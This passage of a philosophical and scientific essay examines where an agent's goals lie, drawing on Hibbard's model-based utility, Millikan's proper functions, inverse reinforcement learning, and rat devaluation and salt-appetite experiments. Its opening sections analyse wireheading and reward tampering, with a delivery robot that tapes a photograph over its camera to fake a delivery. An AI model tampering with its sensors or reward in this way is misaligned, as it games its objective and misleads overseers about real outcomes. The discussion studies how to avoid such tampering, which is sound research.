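Suppose the delivery robot can either carry a parcel to the doorstep, which succeeds nine times in ten, or leave the parcel in the van and tape a photograph of a delivered parcel over its camera. One version of the robot has a utility of 1 when its camera shows a parcel on the step, and 0 otherwise. The other has a utility of 1 when the parcel is on the step in its world model, so $u(h) = P(\text{parcel on step} \mid h, q_0)$. Assume an uncovered camera is always accurate.

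| Action | Expected utility from the camera image | Expected utility from the modelled parcel |
|---|---|---|
| Carry the parcel to the step | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Tape the photograph over the camera | 1 | 0 |

The first robot tapes up the photograph and the second delivers the parcel. After the taping, both would receive the same images. The second robot is not fooled because its history includes its actions as well as its observations, so its model accounts for both the photograph and the parcel in the van. Hibbard stresses that this kind of utility function must depend on actions for this reason.

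It also matters that the robot judges each possible future by what its present model predicts about the parcel. If it valued its own later belief that the parcel had arrived, it could tape up the photograph and arrange to forget having done so, which would be the same problem as the patient's drug. Hibbard also considers agents that can rewrite their own utility functions and shows that, under some common assumptions, they will choose not to.

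In Hibbard's own example, the agent cannot observe the thing it values. Its environment has three true-or-false variables, and the agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it matches the one it never sees. That hidden variable always equals what one of the visible variables was a step earlier, so an agent that keeps looking can match it every time. The visible variable follows a fixed rule but has a 1% chance of breaking it at each step. If the agent stops looking, it will get the first value it has to guess right 99% of the time, and the accuracy of its later guesses will fall towards 50%. Hibbard proves that the agent will not use the delusion box, because the box would hide the visible variables and make its guesses worse.

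The proof covers only this example, not model-based agents in general. Hibbard points out that the incentive depends on the element of chance. In a fully predictable environment, an agent with an accurate model would lose nothing if it stopped looking.

### When the model is wrong

Hibbard's utility function uses a variable in the agent's model, and he says explicitly that this is not the variable in the actual environment. A robot whose map has two house numbers swapped will therefore assign the highest utility to leaving a parcel on the wrong doorstep. The robot has no incentive to deceive itself, but like Williams's drinker, it is still mistaken.

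Such a robot may also have little motive to check its model. The formula uses only the most probable model, so the robot's choices take into account its uncertainty about what is happening within that model, but not its doubts about the model itself. Hibbard partly addresses this by having the agent learn its model under a separate training utility function before it switches to its mature one. He suggests that in many real settings the agent should keep mixing the two functions so that it continues to learn.

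A worse error is possible if nothing in the robot's experience has ever separated the parcel from its image. The simplest model might then use one variable for both. A specified objective of "parcel on the step" could refer to the camera image, and the photograph would again satisfy it. Hibbard's agent avoids this error because it tries out the delusion box during training. When it switches the box off, its observations usually resume their cycle at the point they would have reached without the box. The shortest adequate model therefore includes a world that keeps changing while the box is on.

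Designers also have to connect their words to a model the agent has not yet learned. Hibbard imagines a utility function that is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent must find the parts of its learned model that correspond to John Smith and to his health. It may find no match or several, and a later change in the model's basic categories could break a match that once worked. Hibbard assumes that algorithms for this matching will be available but does not supply them. If matching fails, the agent either fails or keeps learning to try to find a match.

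Later work treated the designers' real aim as something the agent has to discover. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the agent does not know the true utility function $u^*$ over states of the world. It also never sees the inner reward $\check r$, only $r = d_s(\check r)$, where $d_s$ is a self-delusion function that depends on the state $s$ of the world. If the agent has altered its sensor to always report 1, then $d_s(\check r) = 1$ whatever the inner reward is.

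This notation separates the reward that arrives from the reward that would have arrived without interference. Interfering with the process that produces the reward is now usually called *reward tampering*. An agent that wants $r$ has a strong incentive to tamper. An agent that wants to do well according to $u^*$ uses the reward as evidence, and a sensor that always reports 1 provides none. The same paper therefore counts subverting evidence as a form of wireheading, and leaves the related problem of self-modifying agents to a companion paper.

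These results concern agents that maximise a given utility function, but a network trained on reward need not have reward as its goal. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) proposed studying the problem in more realistic versions of the delusion box. Researchers can attach a box to any reinforcement-learning environment, but the paper recommended environments where self-deception is a natural possibility. In a sufficiently rich physics simulation, for example, an agent could probably learn to change what it sees by altering the light waves around it, without being given a box.

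## The views that place a goal in an agent's history or in its behaviour

Suárez and his opponents agreed that an agent must know its end, though they disagreed about what this knowledge contributes to action. Many modern philosophers have dropped this requirement. Some look for an agent's goals in the history that gave it its dispositions, and others in its patterns of behaviour. A thermostat can have a goal on either view, whereas Aquinas would have said that it has an end only because a mind directs it.

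### Wright, Millikan and selected functions

The American philosopher Larry Wright gave a short definition of goal-directed behaviour in *Teleological Explanations* (1976). An agent does B for the sake of G if and only if:

1. B tends to bring about G.
2. B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

A cat that stalks a bird satisfies the definition if stalking tends to lead to a catch and the cat stalks because of that tendency, whether or not it has any idea of a catch. The definition avoids the old objection that a future event cannot cause a present one, because stalking already has this tendency when the cat crouches.

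Wright defined functions similarly. On his definition, the heart's function is to pump blood if pumping results from the heart being there and the heart is there because it pumps. Christopher Boorse soon gave a counterexample in which a scientist notices gas leaking from a hose, bends down to fix it, breathes in the gas and passes out. The leak is still there because it knocks out anyone who tries to repair it, but knocking out scientists is not its function.

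Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, defended a definition that refers explicitly to the past. Roughly, an item has F as its *proper function* if it meets one of two conditions:

1. It is a copy of earlier items that did F, partly because of the features it copies, and it exists because they did F.
2. It comes from a device whose own function is to do F, and which normally does F by producing items like this one.

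A heart meets the first condition because hearts that pumped helped their owners leave descendants with hearts. The leak meets neither condition, because it is not a copy of earlier leaks and no device made it in order to knock people out.

Millikan's main argument for basing function on history is that an item can have a function it fails to perform. A can opener that will not open any can is still a can opener, and a diseased heart still has the function of pumping. If an item's function were something it can do now, neither would have its function. Wright used the word "tends" to allow for failure, but Millikan asks how strong the tendency has to be. Most performances of a mating display may fail to attract a mate, but that is still the display's function, because the display exists thanks to the performances that succeeded.

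Millikan argues that defining a mechanism's function as what it does under normal conditions still requires referring to the past, because nobody can otherwise say which conditions are normal. They cannot be the conditions that mice are in on average. If someone threw every mouse except one into outer space, the average conditions would be those of outer space, and the remaining mouse's main disposition "under normal conditions" would be to explode. She suggests that the relevant conditions are closer to those in which the dispositions of earlier mice helped them survive.

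A mechanism can therefore stop doing what evolution selected it for while keeping its function. It may be broken, like the diseased heart, or it may be intact but in an environment its ancestors never encountered. Some philosophers count only recent selection, so in their view a trait loses its function if it has long since stopped helping organisms survive or reproduce.

Millikan accepts a surprising consequence of this account. If scattered molecules came together by accident to form an exact double of you, none of the double's parts would have a function, even though its heart would beat and its eyes would guide it around the room. She compares the double to fool's gold, which looks like gold but isn't. She means her definition to explain what functions are, as chemists explain what water is, and she doesn't think imaginary cases can refute it.

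The same would hold for the delivery robot. If a disk fault happened to write the exact numbers in its trained network, the resulting robot would deliver parcels just as well but have no selected function. An engineer who fully understood the first robot's network could predict both robots equally well without knowing that only one had been trained. The mechanism causes a robot's movements, while a selected function explains why the mechanism is there.

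The historical view also needs to account for goals that are too new for evolution to have selected, such as drinking a gin and tonic. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, describes this as a common objection to Millikan's theory of mental content, which makes content depend on an evolutionary process.

Her second condition helps here. Her 1984 book, *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*, gives the example of a chameleon, whose pigment system has the function of matching its skin to whatever it sits on. When the chameleon sits on a surface of an entirely new colour, its skin therefore has the function of matching that colour. In the same way, the mechanisms by which we learn and reason can give functions to the new things they produce. Millikan claims that conscious intentions have functions that coincide with their contents.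 On her version of the historical view, then, a man's intention to drink gin does have the function of getting him gin. But she denies that he can tell what he intends just by looking inward, because the intention's content depends partly on a history that he cannot discover that way.

A trained AI system may have several such histories at once. According to *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals*, people can impose different ends on different levels of the same system, from its hardware to the service it provides, and these ends can conflict.

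### Humans and genetic fitness

Researchers who worry about training often use human evolution as a test case. An organism's *inclusive genetic fitness* is, roughly, its success in passing on its genes, both by having offspring and by helping relatives who share those genes. Evolution shaped us by favouring fitness, so if an agent gets its goal from the process that shapes it, we might expect people to pursue fitness.

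Humans mostly don't act for the sake of genetic fitness, even though evolution selected them for it. The AI researcher Nate Soares argued this in a passage that Jacob Cannell (2023) quotes, in order to dispute it, in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. Our ape-like ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. They could not have done these things for the sake of fitness, since they could not reason about anything so abstract. Their descendants can, but learning about fitness did not make it their reason for eating or having sex, and they invented condoms so that they could have sex without conceiving.

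In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), the psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides held that organisms execute adaptations rather than maximise fitness. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, took up the phrase in 2007 and illustrated it with our taste for sugar and fat. When calories were scarce, this taste led people to food they needed. It has not changed now that ice cream is cheap and excess calories do harm, because it never depended on a calculation about fitness.

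One can also question whether evolution ever selected for fitness. A breeder might let her short-legged dogs have six puppies each and her long-legged dogs only two. Genes for short legs would then have three times the fitness of genes for long legs. But the breeder would be selecting for short legs, and the difference in fitness would just measure how strongly she did so. If she came to prefer long legs, genes for long legs would have the higher fitness. Nature has no breeder, but the traits it favours change too. Thick fur, for example, helps in a cold climate but is a burden when the climate warms. On this argument, fitness is a measure of selection and not its target, and we should expect people to have the particular motives that selection favoured, such as love for their children, as most people do. Sexual desire was only one of these motives, and people limited the size of their families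 long before modern contraceptives.

This fits Millikan's definition well, because she assigns functions to particular mechanisms and not to an organism's pursuit of fitness in general. But it doesn't remove the mismatch in Yudkowsky's example. Evolution kept the taste for sugar because it helped people get scarce calories. People who eat too much ice cream still have the taste, but it no longer helps them the way it helped their ancestors.

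Cannell replies that evolution succeeded when measured by the number of copies of a species' genes. If a typical species of great ape scores 1, humans score more than 10,000. He thinks it is a mistake to fault evolution for how it got this result. If intelligence usually turned a species away from reproduction, he argues, we might expect to find the ruins of other clever species that died out. He admits that we could only be having this discussion in a world where our ancestors survived. He adds that some people, such as noble families preoccupied with their bloodlines, do seem to pursue something like fitness.

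A commenter on Cannell's post objected that selection among genes favours a larger share of the next generation, not large total numbers. Suppose a gene makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than their neighbours, but each copy makes every member of the species reproduce slightly less. If there is room for only a fixed number of animals, the gene will spread to the whole species, even if the species dies out as a result. The commenter added that many people knowingly pass up chances to increase their share. Cannell answered that selection also acts on groups and species, and that humans are not a failure by any reasonable measure.

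Even if Cannell is right about humans' evolutionary success, his figures mostly address how many of us there are, whereas Soares's argument is about what each of us wants. A selection process can produce a great deal of what it selects for through agents who never think about it. Soares's point is the relevant one for explaining what motivates an agent, and the evidence supports it.

### Dennett's thermostat

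The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought we could attribute goals to an agent without first settling what is inside it or how that got there. He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the *physical stance*, we apply the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, we assume that a thing will work as designed, as most people do with an alarm clock. From the *intentional stance*, which he set out most fully in *True Believers* (1981), we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to want and, given its situation, what it ought to believe, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Few people could predict a chess computer's next move from its circuits, but a decent player can often predict it by assuming that the computer wants to win.

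For Dennett, anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way has beliefs and desires in the full sense. He did not want this to include objects such as a lectern. Saying that a lectern believes it is in the best possible place and wants to stay there would predict nothing we didn't already know.

We can say that a thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees, believes the room is colder than that, and so turns on the boiler. Dennett accepted this description but pointed out that little ties the thermostat to rooms or heat. Connected to different equipment, the same device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. He then imagined a thermostat that could also see whether people in the room were shivering and order fuel when the boiler ran low. Each addition would rule out some of the things its internal states might be about. Eventually we would say that it represents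 the room's temperature, but Dennett thought there was no exact point at which this became true. On his view, a system with a complex enough pattern of behaviour also has internal representations, and we have no separate test for whether those representations are real.

### One behaviour, many goals

An agent's goal is hard to identify from its behaviour because the same behaviour fits many goals. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell stated the problem precisely in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). *Inverse reinforcement learning* reverses the usual task by starting with a policy and looking for a reward that would make that policy the best one.

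Suppose an agent always takes action $a_1$. The matrix $P_{a_1}$ gives the probability of moving from each state of the world to each other state when it does so, $P_a$ gives the same for some other action $a$, and $R$ lists the reward in each state. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Always taking $a_1$ is then an optimal policy exactly when

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every other action } a.$$

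The part $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$ is the total reward the agent can expect from each state if it keeps acting as it does now. The inequality therefore means that the agent would never gain by acting differently for one step.

If the delivery robot can only be at the van or at the doorstep, and it always goes to the doorstep and stays there, the condition reduces to $r_{\text{step}} \ge r_{\text{van}}$. Rewards of 1 for the doorstep and 0 for the van satisfy it, and so do 100 and 99. Rewards of 0 for both also satisfy it, because an agent that cares about nothing loses nothing by going to the doorstep. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward that makes the agent's actual choices much better than the alternatives, and also preferring small rewards. These are sensible ways to pick one answer, but the observer has to add them to what the behaviour shows.

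Their method also assumes that the agent chooses perfectly. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann dropped this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They treated an agent as a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns rewards into policies and may do so well or badly. An observer sees only the policy $\pi = p(R)$ and tries to infer both $R$ and $p$.

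Suppose the robot always brings parcels to the right doorstep. It may want them there and plan well. It may want to keep them away from the doorstep and plan so badly that it always does the opposite of what would help. It may want nothing and have a planner that produces these movements whatever the reward. Or it may want only to make the movements it makes.

The last three explanations seem absurd, and one might hope to exclude them by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann showed why this doesn't work. Let $K$ be the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Anyone who has a planner and a reward can get the policy by running one on the other, so no pair that fits the policy can be much simpler than the policy itself:

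$$K(p, R) \ge K(\pi) - c_1.$$

Here $c_1$ is a small constant. But one can turn the policy into an absurd pair with a few extra lines of code, such as a planner that ignores its reward and outputs $\pi$. For that pair,

$$K(p', R') \le K(\pi) + c_2.$$

Some absurd explanations are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be. The explanation we would find sensible is probably more complex, because it also has to separate what the agent wants from its mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that an observer needs assumptions about what agents want or how they make mistakes, and that observing more behaviour will not supply them.

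Someone who follows Dennett might not mind having several explanations, as long as they all predict the same behaviour. But the choice between them matters to anyone who wants to help the agent. Clearing the path helps the robot if it wants parcels on the doorstep, but thwarts it if it wants to keep them away and plans perversely.

### What tests of goal-directedness assume

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) take the doubt further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, arguing that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behaviour or by looking inside a system.

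Their main example of a behavioural test is a measure that Matt MacDermott and colleagues published in 2024. It scores a system as more directed towards a goal the better we can predict the system's choices by assuming that it is optimising for that goal. A mouse that takes the best route to some cheese scores higher for wanting cheese than one that wanders at random.

Rajcic and Søgaard point out that somebody has to choose the goals to test. The mouse may take the same route through the maze whether it wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. If the maze contains no cheese, no route is better than random wandering for getting cheese. MacDermott and colleagues give every mouse in that maze a score of zero, so the score cannot be used to distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that doesn't. With a second mouse in the maze, each mouse's best move may depend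 on what the other will do, and the calculation can grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

Identifying goals from a system's internal states raises different problems. Two systems can pursue cheese through entirely different internal processes, so a *probe*, a small program trained to recognise a goal in one system's internal states, may fail on another. Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow, and whose internal states might represent only yellowness. They think part of the mouse's goal may lie in its surroundings.

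They tested the idea by training up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks that involved sorting data points into two groups. They then trained a second program to tell from a network's raw numbers which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance, whether or not they limited it to linear patterns. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly.

The experiment doesn't support so strong a conclusion. A network's numbers determine how it sorts any point. If the two tasks call for different sorting, an experimenter could tell which one a network had learned by giving it some points from each. So the numbers contained the information and Rajcic and Søgaard's program failed to find it, a possibility they partly allow for. Sorting points is also a minimal kind of goal. Their argument about choosing what to test for is more convincing, though it applies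 to much of science. A doctor also has to choose what to test for, yet the patient either has the disease or doesn't. Rajcic and Søgaard would reply that there may be no such fact about goals, and their examples leave that open.

### What competence requires

Behaviour can reveal more about an agent's world model than about its goal, at least if the agent is good at many things. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can achieve enough different goals must have learned how its environment works.

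They assume an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions, and fixed probabilities for what each action leads to. The agent can get from any state to any other and can always see which state it is in. Given a goal, it chooses its actions deterministically. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "reach the engineer, then alert her", or a choice between several sequences. The *depth* $n$ of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent need not be perfect, but for some failure rate $\delta$, it must achieve every goal up to depth $n$ at least $1 - \delta$ times as often as the best possible agent would.

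The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a garden gate opens 70% of the time when the delivery robot pushes it, and we want to find out whether the robot has learned this. We give the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can flash its lamp before it starts pushing, in which case the gate must open on at most $k$ of its next ten pushes, or it can beep, in which case the gate must open on more than $k$. The robot can't influence the gate beyond pushing it, so all it can do is choose the signal that matches the more likely outcome.

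| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ openings | Chance of more than $k$ openings | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Beep |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Beep |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Flash |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Flash |

A perfect robot switches from beeping to flashing at $k = 7$, which tells us that the gate opens about seven times in ten. By offering similar bets about every action in every state, we can recover an estimate $\hat P$ of each probability $P$ in the environment. Richens and colleagues show that the error is at most

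$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a robot that handles goals of depth 101 with a failure rate of 0.1, the estimate for the gate is within about 0.07 of the truth. The estimate improves as the robot becomes more reliable or can handle deeper goals. The requirement does not apply to an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind can have a policy from which nobody could learn anything about the probabilities.

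Real agents will not meet a guarantee that covers every goal. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely at some goals but did well on average. The researchers could still recover the probabilities from these agents with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that choose partly by chance. Agents that choose partly by chance need a failure rate below one half for the theorem to apply.

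The theorem does not show that such an agent represents a goal of its own. The goals are inputs, and the method for recovering the world model requires knowing them. Richens and colleagues compare their method with planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Planning starts with a goal and a world model and finds a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a policy and a world model and finds a goal. Their method starts with a policy and a goal and finds a world model. The theorem does not show what the robot would do if nobody gave it a goal.

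"Contain" also has a weak sense here. Richens and colleagues claim that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A vast table listing the right move for every goal and every history would meet their conditions, although no part of it could be called a map of the garden. The theorem makes it harder to argue that a versatile agent could succeed by reflexes that carry no information about the world, but it leaves open whether anything inside the agent represents what the agent wants.

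The world model that we recover also doesn't have to be the one that the agent acts on. The proof concerns agents that do well in the real environment, so the method recovers the real probabilities. But Richens and colleagues point out that if an agent does well only according to its own model, the same method recovers that model, including any mistakes in it.

### When circumstances change

The views disagree when the delivery robot, which has trained only at front doors with doormats, comes to a house where the mat is at the back. A robot that represents "parcel on a doormat" should go round to the back once it learns where the mat is, without further training, while one with only a reflex may stop at the bare front step.

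The historical view is compatible with either outcome, because training could have produced either mechanism. Training kept the mechanism because it led to scans on the right doorstep, so on this view a robot that leaves the parcel somewhere else has failed at its selected function, however well it reasoned. If training continues at houses like this one, we should expect the mechanism to change.

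Someone who takes the behavioural view has to predict what the robot will do from what it has done so far, and the goals "parcel on a doormat" and "parcel at the front door" fit its past behaviour equally well. Watching it at the new house would rule one of them out. Richens and colleagues note that inverse reinforcement learning can fully determine a reward only from an agent's best policy in several environments. The behavioural view therefore becomes more informative as circumstances vary, but only after someone has observed the new behaviour, and it also relies on assumptions about how rational the robot is.

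Contraception is the standard example of people failing to pursue what evolution favoured, and it is also good evidence that represented goals affect behaviour. Evolution never selected anyone for taking a pill. A woman who takes one to avoid pregnancy would keep taking it if someone secretly replaced it with sugar, and would stop if she found out, so her behaviour depends on what she believes the pill will do. Her sexual desire, however, does not fade when she learns that sex will not lead to a child, as we would expect of an adaptation that works without her representing its purpose. The same person can therefore act on a represented goal and on a disposition that no such goal controls, and we can tell them apart by whether they change when her beliefs about the effects of her behaviour change.

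## Animal experiments on whether motivation needs knowledge of the goal

To test whether a rat acts with a goal in mind, psychologists teach it to work for a food, change what the food is worth to it, and see whether it still does the work. If the rat works because it has the food in mind, its behaviour should change at once, whereas a rat working by reflex should carry on as before until it has had some practice under the new conditions.

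### Making a food worthless

Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. Then, away from the lever, they gave some rats pellets followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. The other rats also got pellets and injections, but never close together. After several rounds, the rats made ill after eating the pellets ate fewer of them. When returned to the lever, they also pressed it less than the other rats did. Psychologists call this procedure *outcome devaluation*.

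During the test the lever produced nothing, which psychologists call testing *in extinction*. If pellets had still arrived, each press would have brought the rat something it disliked, and even a reflex would have weakened. But nothing unpleasant had ever happened at the lever, so to press less, the rats had to combine two facts they had learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that the pellets are now bad. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) gives the same two requirements: the animal must know what its action produces, and it must judge that product by its current needs and desires. The drop in pressing is good evidence that rats can have a represented goal.

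### Learning what a food is worth

In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), Steven Byrnes, who studies the neuroscience of motivation for what it might teach us about controlling future AI, describes how Dickinson accidentally devalued a food for himself. On holiday in Sicily, Dickinson ate watermelon, then drank too much wine that evening and threw up. The next morning he was thirsty and went to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close enough to see the stalls, and he gagged when he put the fruit in his mouth. He had acquired an aversion without knowing it, and went looking for watermelon because he still remembered it as good.

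In an experiment published in 1992, Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets. Half of them had already eaten these pellets when they were not hungry. Before the test, he let half of the rats eat freely and kept the others hungry. Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992), in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, report that the full rats pressed less only if they had previously eaten the pellets on a full stomach. Without that experience, they pressed as much as hungry rats. Psychologists call the missing step *incentive learning*, in which an animal learns what a food is worth in a given state by eating it in that state.

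Lopez and colleagues tested whether the same was true of thirst. They used 32 rats, giving half a lemon-flavoured carbohydrate solution and half sugar-water with bitter quinine. On three days, each rat could drink its solution for half an hour. Some rats were always tested this way after 22.5 hours without water, and others always after unlimited access to it. Then, while thirsty, all the rats learned to press a lever for their solution. Before the final test, half had unlimited water and the rest stayed thirsty. During the 30-minute test, pressing the lever produced nothing.

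| State in which the rat first drank the solution | State at the test | Presses, as a percentage of the last training session |
|---|---|---|
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40 |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107 |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66 |
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53 |

Each row had only eight rats, and the differences among the lower three rows were not statistically reliable. The 40% in the top row did differ reliably from the rest, so losing their thirst made rats press less only if they already knew what the solution was like when they weren't thirsty. When the lever began to deliver the solution again, both groups that were not thirsty pressed less, at 71% and 77% of their training rate, against 96% and 85% for the thirsty groups. All the rats that were not thirsty therefore valued the solution less, but the half without that earlier experience had to taste it before their pressing fell.

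The rats might have been reacting to the chamber, which they associated with the drink, rather than to what the lever produced. To check this, Lopez and colleagues gave 36 more rats a lever and a chain, which brought different solutions. The rats had first drunk one solution when thirsty and the other when not. When tested without thirst, they cut back on the action that had brought the solution they had drunk without thirst. The chamber was the same for both actions, so the rats must have known which action brought which drink.

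These results favour the view that a goal motivates an agent only through what the agent knows about it. A full rat that works like a hungry one is acting on the value it has learned for the food rather than the food's current value to its body. This is true of pressing the lever, but not of everything the rat does. In Balleine's experiment, the pellets arrived behind a flap. Full rats that had never eaten pellets on a full stomach kept pressing the lever but did not open the flap. Hungry rats that had trained on a full stomach pressed slowly but often opened the flap. The smell of food behind the flap might explain this, but Byrnes reports that a more careful experiment in 1995 confirmed that incentive learning matters less for an action whose result is almost immediate.

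Dickinson and Balleine proposed two processes in *Motivational control of goal directed action* (1994). One depends on the animal's knowledge of what its action produces, and a bodily need affects it only through incentive learning. The other, the *Pavlovian* process, depends on signals that come before an event regardless of what the animal does. A need can directly change an animal's response to these signals, even if the animal has never had the food or drink in that state.

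### Habits

Long practice changes the result of outcome devaluation. Extensively trained rats keep pressing for a food after it has become worthless to them, even if they have tasted it since. The usual explanation, as De Wit and colleagues describe it, is that repeated reward strengthens a direct link between the surroundings and the press until the press no longer depends on expecting food. Psychologists call such an action a *habit*. It still has the selected function of bringing food, because that is why training preserved it, but the rat doesn't need to have food in mind.

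Peter Dayan and Kent Berridge suggest another possible explanation in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (2014). They think long training could blur an animal's representation of a food until it expects only something tasty, much as a person who smells cooking may feel hungry without being able to tell what the dish is. An aversion to one particular pellet might not affect so vague an expectation. On this account, a rat that keeps pressing may still represent a goal, though imprecisely, and the devaluation test cannot rule this out.

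It is also unclear whether repetition alone produces habits in people. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues taught people to press keys for two snacks, then let each person eat their fill of one. The 15 people who had practised for three days were more inclined to keep pressing for that snack than the 16 who had practised for one day. De Wit and colleagues tried five times to find this effect, twice by repeating Tricomi's experiment, and failed each time.

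In one of their experiments, 74 students pressed a left or right pedal to avoid an unpleasant shock to the left or right wrist. Thirty-six of them practised twice with each signal and 38 practised 33 times. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that it would receive no more shocks. The students who had practised longer were no more likely to keep pressing the now useless pedal. However, 33 trials is little practice compared with years of locking the same front door, and telling people that a shock is no longer possible encourages them to think about what they are doing.

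Some newer methods have had more success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that longer training with a game on a phone app did make people less sensitive to devaluation. But the most engaged players were more likely to stay goal-directed, even though they had more training and more rewards. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports inflexible responses after about an hour. However, the researchers had to exclude about half the participants in one version of the task and 30% in another, and they have not yet compared the task's results with people's everyday habits. How often a person has repeated an action is therefore a poor guide to whether they still do it for its result.

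### The salt experiment

In all the experiments described so far, animals without the relevant experience kept acting on an outdated value. *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) reports an exception. Robinson and Berridge put twelve rats, one at a time, in a chamber where a metal lever sometimes came out of the wall with a sound. A tube then squirted water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A lever in the opposite wall, with a different sound, was followed by a squirt of sugar water, and a third lever was followed by nothing. Pressing the levers had no effect. The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

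After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that produce a strong appetite for salt by mimicking the brain signals of sodium deficiency. The rats had never been in this state. The next day, the levers came out again but no liquid followed. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They had not yet tasted salt in their new state, so they could not have learned that it was now pleasant. The sugar lever was as attractive as before, and the rats still ignored the lever that predicted nothing.

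Later that day, the rats tasted the very strong salt solution again and showed 40 times as many signs of enjoying it, such as licking their paws, as on any previous day. Once their sodium had returned to normal, they partly went back to avoiding the salt lever, even though they had liked the solution the last time they tasted it. Their response followed the state of their bodies in both directions. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that the training with sugar may have helped the rats to treat a metal lever as attractive, but this would not explain why only their response to the salt lever changed.

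### A known taste or an unknown good

The rats knew the taste of salt well, though they had never found it pleasant, so the experiment does not show that their need for salt drew them towards something good they knew nothing about. Robinson and Berridge think the lever brought back a memory of saltiness, which the rats' brains evaluated afresh in their new state.

Dayan and Berridge support this by considering what the lever's appearance could have called up. If it had called up only a stored value, the value would have been negative, because every experience of the salt lever had been bad. To change their response to this lever and not the others, the rats needed information about which taste it predicted. The point also applies to a formula that Robinson and Berridge take from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009). In simplified notation, it gives the attraction of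 a signal $s_t$ as

$$\tilde V(s_t) = (r_t + \log \kappa) + \gamma V(s_{t+1}).$$

Here $r_t$ is the value the animal has learned for what the signal predicts, $\kappa$ represents the current state of its brain and body, and the last term adds the discounted value of later events. Suppose no later events matter and the salt lever has a learned value of −2. In the normal state, $\kappa$ is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the lever remains repulsive. If salt appetite raises $\kappa$ to 55, its natural logarithm is about 4 and the lever's attraction becomes 2. With the same $\kappa$, the attraction of the lever that predicts nothing would rise from 0 to 4, but the rats ignored that lever. So $\kappa$ must depend on the predicted taste as well as on the body, and the animal has to represent the taste before its need for salt can change the lever's attraction.

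The experiment therefore doesn't show that an animal can pursue something it doesn't represent at all. But it counts against a stronger version of the view that goals move us only as known, which says that an agent must already have learned that a thing is good. Someone who agrees with Socrates that we want only what seems good to us can reply that salt seemed good to the rats as soon as they needed it. This reply is reasonable if something can seem good without a belief drawn from experience. Suárez's account also fits the case quite well, since he held that knowledge brings an object near and that its goodness then moves us. But the drugs worked by mimicking the signals of a shortage, so the immediate cause of the attraction was the signal, not the good that salt would do.

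The rats' goal is harder to identify. Salt had always arrived without the rats doing anything, and the lever was not salty, so a rat planning how to get salt would have had no reason to chew on the metal. The lever seems to have acquired some of the salt's appeal. The case resembles that of Davidson's climber, whose frightening thought made him loosen his grip unintentionally, except that the rats' response was directed at an object and came from a specific memory.

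Robinson and Berridge link the change to brain areas that use dopamine. In separate rats, they found that the salt lever and salt appetite together produced up to 17 times more of a marker of neural activity than normal in one of these areas, the nucleus accumbens. This doesn't show that the activity caused the attraction. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens did not affect salt appetite, but the experiment did not measure attraction to a lever.

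### Innate needs and learned goals

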